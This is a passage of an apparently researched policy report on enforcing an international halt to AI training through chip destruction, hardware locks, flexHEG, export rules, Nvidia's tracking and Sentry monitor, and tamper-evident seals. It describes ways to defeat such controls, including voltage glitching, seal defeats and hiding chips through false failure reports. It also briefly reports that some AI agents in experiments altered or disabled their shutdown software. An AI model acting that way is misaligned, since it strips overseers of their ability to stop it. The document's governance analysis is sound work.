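Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran stored most of the affected equipment and permanently damaged a few items. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) says Iran had to dismantle two-thirds of its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, before the agreement took full effect in January 2016. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, all the dismantled machines were to be stored at Natanz under IAEA surveillance.

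Natanz was also Iran's main enrichment site, so the stored machines were close to the halls where they could run again. Iran had another year to clear the surplus machines and related equipment from its underground plant at Fordow. The IAEA verified on 15 January 2017 that Iran had done so (Amano, 2017, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal*).

The IAEA (2016) reported that Iran had gone further with one group of centrifuges at the pilot plant in Natanz, removing their rotors (the parts that spin) and injecting the machines with epoxy resin. A stored rotor can go back into a clean machine, but cleaning hardened resin out of a precision centrifuge would probably be harder than building a new one.

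Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak could have produced plutonium. Iran removed the reactor's *calandria*, the vessel at the centre of the core, and filled the vessel's openings with concrete, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*. The IAEA (2016) reported that the vessel then stayed in Iran.

Disabling the vessel made foreign custody unnecessary, because an owner can safely keep a part that nobody can use. The centrifuges still worked, so the value of storing them depended on continued monitoring, and the IAEA later lost much of its camera coverage in Iran.

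Server trays are more like centrifuges than like the Arak vessel. A reactor has one core vessel, and a replacement is a large engineering project. Trays are interchangeable and easy to carry, so filling one with resin achieves nothing if the owner has a spare. The value of permanently disabling trays therefore depends on an accurate count of those that remain.

### Destruction under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare their chemical weapons production facilities and let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues write that states have declared 97 such facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. This shows that governments will sometimes let outsiders confirm the destruction of militarily valuable equipment on their own territory. In some ways, AI chips would be harder to inspect. A factory has a fixed address, and inspectors can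 return years later to see whether anyone has rebuilt it. Accelerators are small and numerous, so inspectors would have to identify each one before destroying it.

Under the draft AI agreement, broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without oversight, and inspectors must use approved methods and record the result in a destruction certificate. Owners may not salvage or resell parts from these chips without permission.

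The draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors have seen them destroyed, so an owner gains nothing just by reporting a failure. Without this rule, an owner could easily remove working chips from the register by reporting them as broken. Accelerators often fail in large clusters, so such a report would arouse little suspicion. An owner of 10,000 H100s that falsely reported 5% of them in this way would have 500 untracked accelerators, about 31 times the number allowed outside declared facilities. A chip that really is broken may also be repairable, or contain memory that someone could use elsewhere.

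Without the ban on unsupervised destruction, an owner could also show inspectors a bin of fragments and claim that they came from 500 accelerators, when they came from 300 accelerators and some old graphics cards.

### What it takes to destroy a chip

The draft leaves the approved methods to an unwritten annex, so the requirements have to be worked out from how an accelerator is built. An accelerator does its calculations in one or more thin pieces of silicon called *dies*. Stacks of fast memory sit beside the dies in the same package, which is attached to a circuit board.

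Cutting the board's connectors or smashing its power circuits stops the accelerator from working but may leave its most valuable part, the chip package, intact. A skilled workshop can then remove the package and solder it to another board. Covering the board in resin, as Iran did with its centrifuges, may not work either, because heat or solvents might remove the resin without harming the silicon.

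Permanently destroying a chip requires breaking its silicon die. A crack or hole through the die would almost certainly ruin it by cutting the tiny wires that carry power and signals, but inspectors might find it hard to tell whether a drill had hit the die or just the packaging around it. Shredding or crushing the entire package is easier to check and also destroys the memory. Future chips might instead contain fuses that permanently disable them, though inspectors would have to trust the circuit that blows the fuses.

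Before destroying an accelerator, inspectors would need to match its serial number to the register and test that it is genuine, since a label is easy to move to a worthless board. A broken chip may not respond to a test, so they might have to X-ray it or open its package. They would then watch the destruction and sign the certificate. The 10,000 trays in the example hold 40,000 accelerators. A single inspection line processing one a minute for ten hours a day would take about 67 days, so finishing within a month would require several lines.

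Price is another obstacle. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the computing capacity in the 10,000 trays would be worth about $3 billion. Their owner would presumably expect compensation.

### Whether to make the loss permanent

Destruction prevents the owner from breaking out of an agreement quickly, at least with the hardware that inspectors know about. Other states have only days to detect a violation and respond if the removed trays are in a storeroom. If the trays are destroyed, the owner has to buy or make new ones, which takes much longer and is easier to notice. Destruction also ends the need to guard the hardware for years. Scher and colleagues see destroying all existing AI chips as the only feasible alternative, for now, to gathering them in monitored facilities.

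The political argument for reversible measures is that states will accept them sooner. In 2007, North Korea insisted that more irreversible steps would require matching concessions, according to slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It also slowed the removal of fuel rods when it thought the other countries were late in meeting their commitments. In June 2008, it complained that it had completed 80% of the disablement steps but received only 36% of the promised energy aid.

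The ability to reverse the disablement gave North Korea a way to put pressure on the other parties, and it probably made the agreement possible. Iran's experience shows why a state might want the same protection. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran could respond by expanding its enrichment again, but it could not reuse the old Arak reactor vessel.

Reversible measures also preserve useful hardware. If researchers found a way to make advanced AI safe, or inspectors learned to verify what chips are doing, owners could use their stored accelerators again. This benefit shrinks over time because accelerators usually have a useful life of only a few years. After a decade in storage, they would have lost most of their value.

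A drawback of mass destruction is that the more hardware states destroy, the more a cheat gains by hiding some. A hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators matters little while other countries have millions, but it could become one of the most powerful in the world if everyone else destroyed theirs. Gathering working chips in known places avoids this problem, and Scher and colleagues point out that it would also let other states disable the chips more easily if the owner persistently broke the agreement.

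On balance, the case for destroying working accelerators at the start of an agreement is weak, unless the parties expect the agreement to collapse within months. Storing the scarcest parts in another country gives much of the same delay for less money, as long as the owner trusts the custodian to return them.

The draft agreement would also make some of the loss of compute permanent without destroying usable chips. It would let the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, while inspectors destroyed accelerators as they wore out. If an accelerator lasts five years, inspectors would destroy about a fifth of the stock each year, and the council could shrink the total by approving fewer replacements. This would be far too slow to prevent a breakout in the first year or two, when most of the existing chips would still work.

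## Locks built into chips and servers

A hardware lock is a mechanism in a chip, board or server that prevents or limits operation unless some condition is met. Inspectors have to reach accelerators to unplug, remove or destroy them, but a lock can keep working in a building that no inspector enters. The disadvantage is that the owner has the chip and can spend months attacking the lock in private.

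Most designs rely on digital signatures. The key-holder signs messages with a secret number, the *private key*. The chip contains a matching *public key*, which can be used to check signatures but not to forge them. Even an owner who reads every circuit in the chip can't sign a valid message, though they may find a way to make the chip skip the check.

### Licences that expire

With *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, and someone has to keep renewing it. Gabriel Kulp and his colleagues at RAND proposed this in the same 2024 paper as the fixed set. A simple version would work like this:

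1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores the licensor's public key in it.
2. The licensor writes a short file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance, such as 90 days or a certain number of operations, and signs it.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip's *firmware*, the low-level code that runs the hardware, checks the signature and the identity. It also checks that the serial number is higher than the last one, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
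4. The chip counts down the allowance. At zero, it stops or slows down until someone loads a new licence.

The licensing is "offline" because the owner can bring the file on a memory stick. The chip never needs an internet connection.

A time limit requires a clock that the owner can't set back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for a more elaborate lock. A limit on the number of operations doesn't need a clock, but a chip that is switched off uses none of its allowance. During a long pause, the owner could save the remaining operations and later use them all on one forbidden run.

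The length of a licence determines how soon a refusal to renew it takes effect. Suppose a hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents has 90-day licences that expire on different dates. If the licensor stops renewing them, half the chips will still work 45 days later. The whole hall could break the draft agreement's training ban in about 28 hours, so 90 days of computing would be enough for almost 80 training runs of that size. Licences would have to last about a day to enforce the ban. A computer can easily sign 10,000 small licence files a day, but a two-day fault at the licensor would then stop every chip.

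The key-holder could be the manufacturer, a government or an international body. If it lost the private key, nobody could renew licences, and chips everywhere would stop as their allowances ran out. Engineers would have to install a new public key in each one. A thief who copied the key could issue licences for smuggled chips indefinitely, and the key-holder might not notice, because it would still have the original. But the thief could not use the key to stop other people's chips remotely.

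Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update could add a lock to accelerators already sold, making them depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Chips with Secure Boot load only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an owner could not run their own version without the lock. Some also have rollback protection, which prevents a return to older firmware. Because the firmware must be signed, adding the lock would probably require substantial help from the chip's designers, although makers of other components on the board could modify their own firmware instead.

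Such a lock would be only as strong as the security already in the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip with no protection against this, the check wrongly succeeds. An attacker would have to repeat this work on each chip, whereas a stolen key could unlock them all. The reversal time therefore depends more on whether one method works on thousands of chips than on how hard it is to defeat a single lock.

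The owner also has to install the update. Inspectors could watch this at a declared facility, but nobody can make a smuggler install the update.

### Commands that disable a chip remotely

A chip with a remote switch works until it receives an order to stop. Its server keeps a connection open to computers run by the holder of a signing key, or contacts them at intervals. The key-holder signs an order that names one chip or a batch. Firmware on the chip checks the signature and carries out the order, perhaps by halting the processor, deleting its own code or permanently damaging the circuits.

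A remote shutdown command could stop a chip in seconds, which would help in an emergency if the owner is cooperative or unreachable. But an owner who wants to keep computing can block the command or disconnect from the internet. A licence that expires works better against this tactic, because a chip that receives no renewal eventually stops.

The manufacturer would most likely hold the key because it controls the firmware, but a government could demand its own key. If the holder lost the key, it could no longer stop running chips and might be unable to restore those it had already disabled. Theft of the key would be much more dangerous than with a licence, because the thief could shut down every connected chip at once, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

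A manufacturer could probably add a remote command to existing chips through signed firmware, but again only if the owner installs it.

### Erasing keys and blowing fuses

A tamper response protects the other locks against physical attack. An enclosure with sensors surrounds the chip, and a small circuit monitors them. If someone opens or drills into the enclosure, the circuit erases the secret keys inside. The circuit needs its own power source, or an attacker could unplug the chip first.

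Without its keys, a chip can't prove its identity, sign a report that others will believe or decrypt data meant for it, but its arithmetic circuits are unharmed. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish *covert* adversaries, who want to look compliant, from *overt* ones, who no longer care whether they look compliant. Evidence of tampering may be enough to deter a covert adversary, but stopping an overt one requires permanently disabling the accelerator before the attacker gets past the lock.

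Blowing enough fuses in the right places on a chip would disable it beyond practical repair. A fuse is a microscopic link that a strong current breaks permanently, and manufacturers already use fuses to record settings and serial numbers.

An attacker would want to steal the chip's identity key. If the attacker extracts it before the sensors react, an ordinary computer could impersonate the chip and send false reports while the real one trains a forbidden model. The tamper response has no key to steal, because no outsider needs one to set it off.

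If a lock triggered by accident, the owner would lose a working accelerator, worth about $31,000 at the 2025 price for H100s. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a hall of 10,000 would lose ten a year, probably fewer than it loses to ordinary faults. A badly designed sensor that reacted to heat or vibration could do far more damage, because either might affect every chip in the hall at once.

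Engineers could fit an enclosure around a board already in use, but they can't add fuses to finished silicon. A retrofitted enclosure would have to respond to tampering by destroying the accelerator in some other way or by only erasing keys.

### The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a design called flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The design puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*. This separate general-purpose processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions going to or from the chip.

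The guarantee processor can encrypt this data and sign claims about the chip's work. Many of these processors can exchange signed messages to support a joint claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. Outsiders could check the claim without learning the exact number or seeing the model.

Enforcement is optional. The guarantee processor could, for instance, require a valid licence for any computation above a set size. Withholding the licence would then stop large training runs but not smaller jobs. The chip's owner, a group of states that must agree, or someone in between could have the power to set and change the rules.

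To keep security fixes and rules current, Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs firmware updates regularly, such as every three months. But whoever approves the updates could also stop the chip by withholding one, so the requirement would work like an expiring licence.

Tampering would always cause the enclosure to erase the secret keys on both processors, and the parties could choose a version that also permanently disables the AI chip by blowing many of its fuses. Petrie and colleagues would make the tamper sensors and response self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. The guarantee processor accepts updates and messages from outside, and a hacker might find a flaw in it. If it could also blow the fuses, one attack might destroy a whole country's accelerators.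 With the two separated, the hacker could presumably still block the chips, but engineers could restore them.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027 and compare several ways to add it:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
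|---|---|---|
| Build it into new chips or boards | Best security and access to data | Slowest; needs the manufacturer's help |
| Add parts to existing hardware | Quicker, and less dependent on the manufacturer | The owner may find the added parts easier to detach |
| Change the firmware | Needs no new hardware | Limited to the security already in the chip |
| Run checking software on the server's ordinary processors | The easiest for third parties to create | Software is much easier to modify or replace |

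Building such a lock into all leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, bringing the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Even then, someone could use the older chips to break the draft agreement's training ban, which applies to training runs well below the most advanced.

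Adding a separate guarantee processor to the server could shorten the wait. It might plug into a spare slot or replace the network card, but the enclosure would then have to prevent the owner from separating the processor from the accelerator. Owners would also tolerate only a limited increase in cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that an increase of 1 to 2% would be a significant burden in typical conditions. They put the threshold at 5% if regulations required the system and 20% if it had high-level support. For 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices, 5% is about $16 million.

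### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring security measures for exported AI chips under the Chip Security Act, but these would help find smuggled chips rather than disable them. The separate AI Kill Switch Act concerns developers' ability to shut down their own systems.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives a detailed version of the Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor of the Act in the House, offered it on 28 June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sold abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern, such as China.

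The mechanism would not have to be in the chip. Periodic on-site audits could qualify, and so could regular confirmation from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or software that estimates a chip's location. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

The amendment says the section must not be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means blocking a chip outside a permitted area. The section also does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware. This wording does not forbid the Secretary from using other powers, but the authority to require a disabling lock would have to come from elsewhere.

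The US Senate version introduced in May 2025 was stricter in some ways. It would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days. It also called for a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Huizenga's text does not include that phrase, but it would still have the Secretary study ways to prevent unauthorised use of exported chips.

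The bill has wide support in Congress. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, but the House passed a version without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). In November, the Trump administration had still not endorsed the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

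On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the text had changed little. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet released or voted on the final version of this one, so the wording could still differ from Huizenga's.

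### Nvidia's tracking software and China's suspicions

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does some of what the Act would require. Data-centre operators install it, and the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers helps to show roughly where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a similar method in which a server at a known location sends a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying its identity to another machine.

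HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* reports Nvidia's statement that its software can't control or shut down GPUs remotely, and that the data is read-only and flows in one direction. The software is open source, so outside researchers can check this.

The software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting sites, but had not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

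A smuggler who deletes the program still has a working accelerator. But Nvidia would know which customer's chips had stopped reporting and could refuse to sell that customer more. That would seriously hurt a large cloud company that needs new chips every year, but would have little effect on a front company set up for a single purchase.

Nvidia changed its policy on tracking but not on remote shutdown, which it had firmly opposed in 2025. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain possible back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American calls to put tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It gave no public evidence that the H20 contained either.

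Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should never have them. He argued that a permanent control outside the user's power would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He considered such a control very different from software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software.

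Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position because it wanted to sell chips in China, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong. Still, a company can't easily prove that closed hardware has no hidden switch, and a government that already distrusts the company has little reason to accept its word.

### Nvidia's Sentry

In September 2026, Nvidia announced a product that the press called a kill switch. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes a platform with two layers. The first, OpenShell, is software that runs an AI agent in an isolated environment and controls which files, networks, tools and credentials it can use. The agent has no permissions by default. The second, Sentry, monitors the agent from a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. Nvidia claims that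 Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted environment.

The separation is useful because an agent that gains control of the main processor does not automatically control the monitor. This addresses one weakness of shutdown software, which some agents altered or disabled in the experiments Világgazdaság described.

Sentry stops a piece of software but leaves the accelerators available for other work. The business that runs the agent also decides what the agent may do, so it could train a forbidden model by permitting the work or by using servers without Sentry. Sentry could therefore help with an emergency stop, but it would not enforce a pause or keep smuggled chips from working.

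FlexHEG could use similar hardware, since Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor. The main difference is who has control. A flexHEG network card could enforce rules that its owner can't change alone, inside an enclosure that the owner can't open without consequences.

### Security and sovereignty objections

A mechanism that can stop thousands of chips is an attractive target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that even the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act could give attackers a way to disable chips. It compares these mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that let officials with the right keys decrypt phone calls. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included it.

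The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Act, because a site audit or a program that only reports location is far less dangerous than a master key. It is a better argument against remote shutdown, because even if a government kept the signing key in a guarded vault, the firmware of every chip that accepts its orders could still have faults.

Buyers have another reason to object, even if the security is perfect. A government that controls the licences could refuse to renew them during an unrelated dispute over trade or territory, when the buyer's banks, hospitals and armed forces might depend on the chips. It could also extract concessions just by threatening to refuse. A country that can buy chips without such a lock would have good reason to do so.

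In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, a former congressman says he fears that the Chip Security Act and two related bills will help Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He cites as a precedent his 1998 vote to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of these rules.

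Huawei's growth is weak evidence about locks, since China has other reasons to want its own chip industry and American rules already keep Nvidia's best chips out. But the satellite case shows that buyers may avoid a supplier whose government imposes conditions on them. Huizenga's text partly allows for this, since the Secretary of Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition.

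FlexHEG's design would be fully open source, so a buyer's engineers could search it for back doors. They would still need to know that the delivered chips matched the published design, and Petrie and colleagues accept that all parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain was monitored. The accelerator's design could remain a trade secret. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne recommend giving the open processor direct access to the accelerator's data, so that verification doesn't depend on trusting its undisclosed circuits.

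A second reply is to split the signing key. Cryptographers can divide a key into shares so that a set number of holders must cooperate to sign anything. If any *k* of *n* holders can issue a licence, the system survives the loss of *n* − *k* shares, a thief needs *k* of them, and *n* − *k* + 1 holders can stop renewals by refusing to sign:

| Holders needed to renew | Shares that can be lost | Shares a thief needs | Refusals that stop renewals |
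|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China held the only signing keys and either could sign alone, each could license its own chips, so the lock would restrain neither. If both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. The veto in Scher and colleagues' draft has the opposite effect, since it apparently lets a member of the Executive Council block an order to power off its own data centres. A neutral third keyholder would prevent either country from deciding alone, but both would have to trust it.

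The third reply is to avoid remote access. An offline licence needs no permanent connection, and flexHEG's tamper response can't receive outside commands. These features make a sudden mass shutdown by a hacker much less likely. They protect less against political pressure, because a government can still withhold the next licence, and the buyer would have only until the current one expired to find other chips.

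Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, meaning uses that no later decision could forbid. A buyer could insist on this protection for processing hospital records or for models below a certain size. This would give the seller's government less power over ordinary users, but the protected uses would have to be defined narrowly enough that nobody could disguise a forbidden training run as one of them.

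## Seals and enclosures that reveal tampering

A hardware lock tries to stop a chip from working, but a seal only shows afterwards that someone has opened a door, a plug or a case. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied seals for 15 years and make the same distinction between seals, which record entry, and locks, which are meant to physically deter it.

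A seal's value depends on who checks it, how often and how well. Suppose an inspector seals a rack in January and comes back in July. If the owner opens the rack in February, the inspector won't find out until July, and then only by looking closely enough to tell the original seal from a repaired or substituted one.

Seals also have to cover every way to power the server or reach the hardware. A large server usually has several power supplies, so a sealed plug on one lead proves little if the owner can use another. A seal on a rack's front door is likewise weak evidence if the owner can unscrew the side panels.

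### Types of seal and how inspectors read them

The IAEA has used seals on nuclear material and equipment since the 1960s, and its practice is the closest working model for sealing AI hardware. In 2023, it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities.

The traditional seal is a loop of wire closed by a metal cap. The inspector threads a stranded wire through the item and into a small metal base, then snaps on a copper cap. The cap and base have unique markings inside. At the next visit, according to the IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect*, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the originals. The inspector may therefore leave the site without knowing whether the seal was genuine. In 2021, the agency verified over 17,000 passive seals,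 which need no power.

A newer seal removes the delay because inspectors can check it on the spot with a handheld reader, which also records who attached it, where and when. The IAEA makes the seal from aluminium and polycarbonate and etches unique patterns into the parts. Inspectors can fit it without tools. By mid-2025 it was gradually replacing the copper seal, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

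Fibre-optic seals use a cable with many thin optical cores instead of a wire. In the COBRA seal, closing the seal body cuts some of the cores at random. The inspector shines a light through the cable and photographs the pattern of cores that still carry light. A photograph taken at the next visit should show the same pattern. The IAEA deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside metal cap seals, so that a cheat has to defeat two different devices on the same container.

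An electronic seal also uses an optical loop, but it keeps checking that light is getting through and logs when someone opens the loop and for how long. The IAEA has begun to replace its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. "Asymmetric" presumably means the seal signs its log with a private key, as a licensor signs a chip licence. The agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

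Inspectors can also use a random surface as a seal, for example by brushing clear varnish mixed with glitter over a screw and photographing it from several angles. The flakes settle randomly, so the pattern is very hard to reproduce, and nobody can turn the screw without cracking the varnish. This would suit servers, whose cases have many small screws and few places to thread a wire. On a much larger scale, IAEA inspectors in Canada used a laser mapping system in 2024 to verify casks of spent nuclear fuel.

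The right type of seal for AI hardware depends largely on how quickly the owner could use the sealed hardware. The owner of a large hall could break the draft agreement's training ban about a day after a restart, so other states would need an electronic seal that reports an opening at once, or a camera on the door. Passive seals suit parts stored in another country better, because the owner can't quickly put them back into use.

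Cameras and seals also protect each other. A camera records what happens in the months between visits, while seals reveal tampering in places it can't see. Because someone might tamper with the camera itself, the IAEA puts its current models in tamper-indicating containers, with long-lasting batteries in case the power is cut and three layers of cryptographic protection for the images.

### Independent tests of seals

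Los Alamos researchers tried to get past a wide range of seals without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. They succeeded every time.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that quick, low-tech methods defeated all 79 passive seals examined, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, with the protection of computers and storage media in mind. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed another 198 in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. The most expensive seals the team analysed cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price was a poor guide to security. Electronic seals were also often very easy to defeat, according to a team statement quoted in DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it*. The trade magazine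 reports that many of the container seals tested took less than two minutes to defeat.

The tests that produced the 100% defeat rate measured something narrower than the security of a sealed site. The researchers could practise on sample seals in a laboratory, whereas a cheat in a data hall might have to defeat hundreds of seals without making a mistake or appearing on camera. Los Alamos National Laboratory itself stressed that one defeated seal doesn't mean the whole security programme has failed. The tests are also more than 20 years old. The IAEA's newer seals may well be better, although there appear to be no comparable public tests of them.

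The advice from this work is mostly about people. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, tells buyers that every seal can be defeated and that the best choice depends on the adversary, the consequences of failure, the doors and containers, and the staff and their training, among other things. He warns that manufacturers, vendors and users all tend to overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. The team also concluded that minor, cheap changes could greatly improve many seals, and that how people use a seal matters more than which type they buy.

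Using seals well on AI hardware would mean keeping unused seals locked away from the owner, storing reference photographs outside the owner's country, and giving inspectors enough time. A hall of 10,000 H100s with one seal on each eight-chip server would have 1,250 seals. An inspector checking them all in a five-hour visit would have about 14 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to notice careful tampering.

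Johnston and Warner, in *Anti-Evidence Seals*, propose four electronic devices that hold a secret from the start and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve a trace of the opening, which an intruder may be able to repair or hide. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to recreate information that no longer exists. Designers of secure computer hardware use much the same idea.

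### Enclosures around electronics

Most seals guard a single joint, but an enclosure has to detect entry from any direction, including through its walls. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to leave a trace for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive one also has to erase keys or disable the chip by itself, so it needs sensors that are always on.

A common sensor is a conductive mesh, a long, thin conductor that the manufacturer embeds in the enclosure and folds back and forth to cover the whole surface. A circuit inside measures the conductor's electrical resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). Drilling or cutting through the wall disrupts the conductor and changes the reading. Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure that sends out radio waves and measures how they bounce around inside, which a foreign object would change. The enclosure's developers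 have so far reported detection tests only with metal probes.

Further sensors can measure radiation, laser light, voltage and sudden changes in temperature. Several independent sensors are safer than one because an attacker has no single part to disable. A battery keeps them running if the owner cuts the power. An accelerator in use could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any that stopped sending it.

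Banks and governments already use enclosures like these for small processors that guard cryptographic keys. The American standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four security levels. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how their protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but they can't say how much each device would cost to break.

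Nobody appears to have published test results for a tamper-responsive enclosure built around a data-centre accelerator. One flexHEG prototype exists, but it monitors a chip's work through detailed power measurements and provides little evidence about whether anyone could break in. Ansari classes flexHEG as still needing research and development, and cites its designers' view that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

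### Keys that depend on an undamaged enclosure

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) turns tiny random differences between manufactured parts into a secret key. Memory cells are a common source of these differences. When a memory chip powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight imperfections make most cells favour the same value every time. The circuit reads thousands of cells and calculates a key from their values. The chip doesn't need to store the key while it is off, so an attacker can't find it by scanning an unpowered chip.

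The same method can protect an enclosure. The circuit measures electrical properties of a mesh in the wall and derives the key from them. These properties vary randomly from one enclosure to the next. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer produce the right key, so the device can't sign a report that inspectors would accept. Because the damage itself destroys the key, the enclosure doesn't need a battery to keep a sensor running.

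Measurements also drift a little with temperature and age, so engineers have to decide how much change to tolerate. Too little tolerance could make a warm day look like an attack and lock out an honest owner, but with too much, a very small hole might not affect the key.

Petrie and Aarne identify further limits. Producing the key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor responds in about a millisecond, so stopping some attacks requires both. The circuit must also handle the key to use it, and a skilled attacker might read it from the wiring at that moment. Designers can counter this by placing those wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh.

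The last limit matters most for a long pause. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. An attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every chip they opened, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. A PUF is therefore good at showing that someone has opened an enclosure but much weaker at stopping them from using what is inside.

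Ansari also mentions PUFs as a possible way to identify individual chips in a registry. A chip's identity would come from its own silicon rather than a label. The idea's security and feasibility need more research.

### Sealing a chip, a server, a rack or a room

Petrie and Aarne write that the protected boundary could enclose anything from one chip to an entire data centre. The table compares four choices of boundary for a hall of 10,000 H100s, with eight in each server and four servers in each rack. For illustration, it assumes that 5% of accelerators fail each year and that replacing one means opening the enclosure.

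| Boundary | Enclosures needed | Chips exposed by one breach | Enclosures opened for repair in a year | Cooling while in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10,000 | 1 | 5% | Heat has to cross a thin wall, or the cooler has to fit inside |
| Server | 1,250 | 8 | 34% | Air or coolant has to pass through each case |
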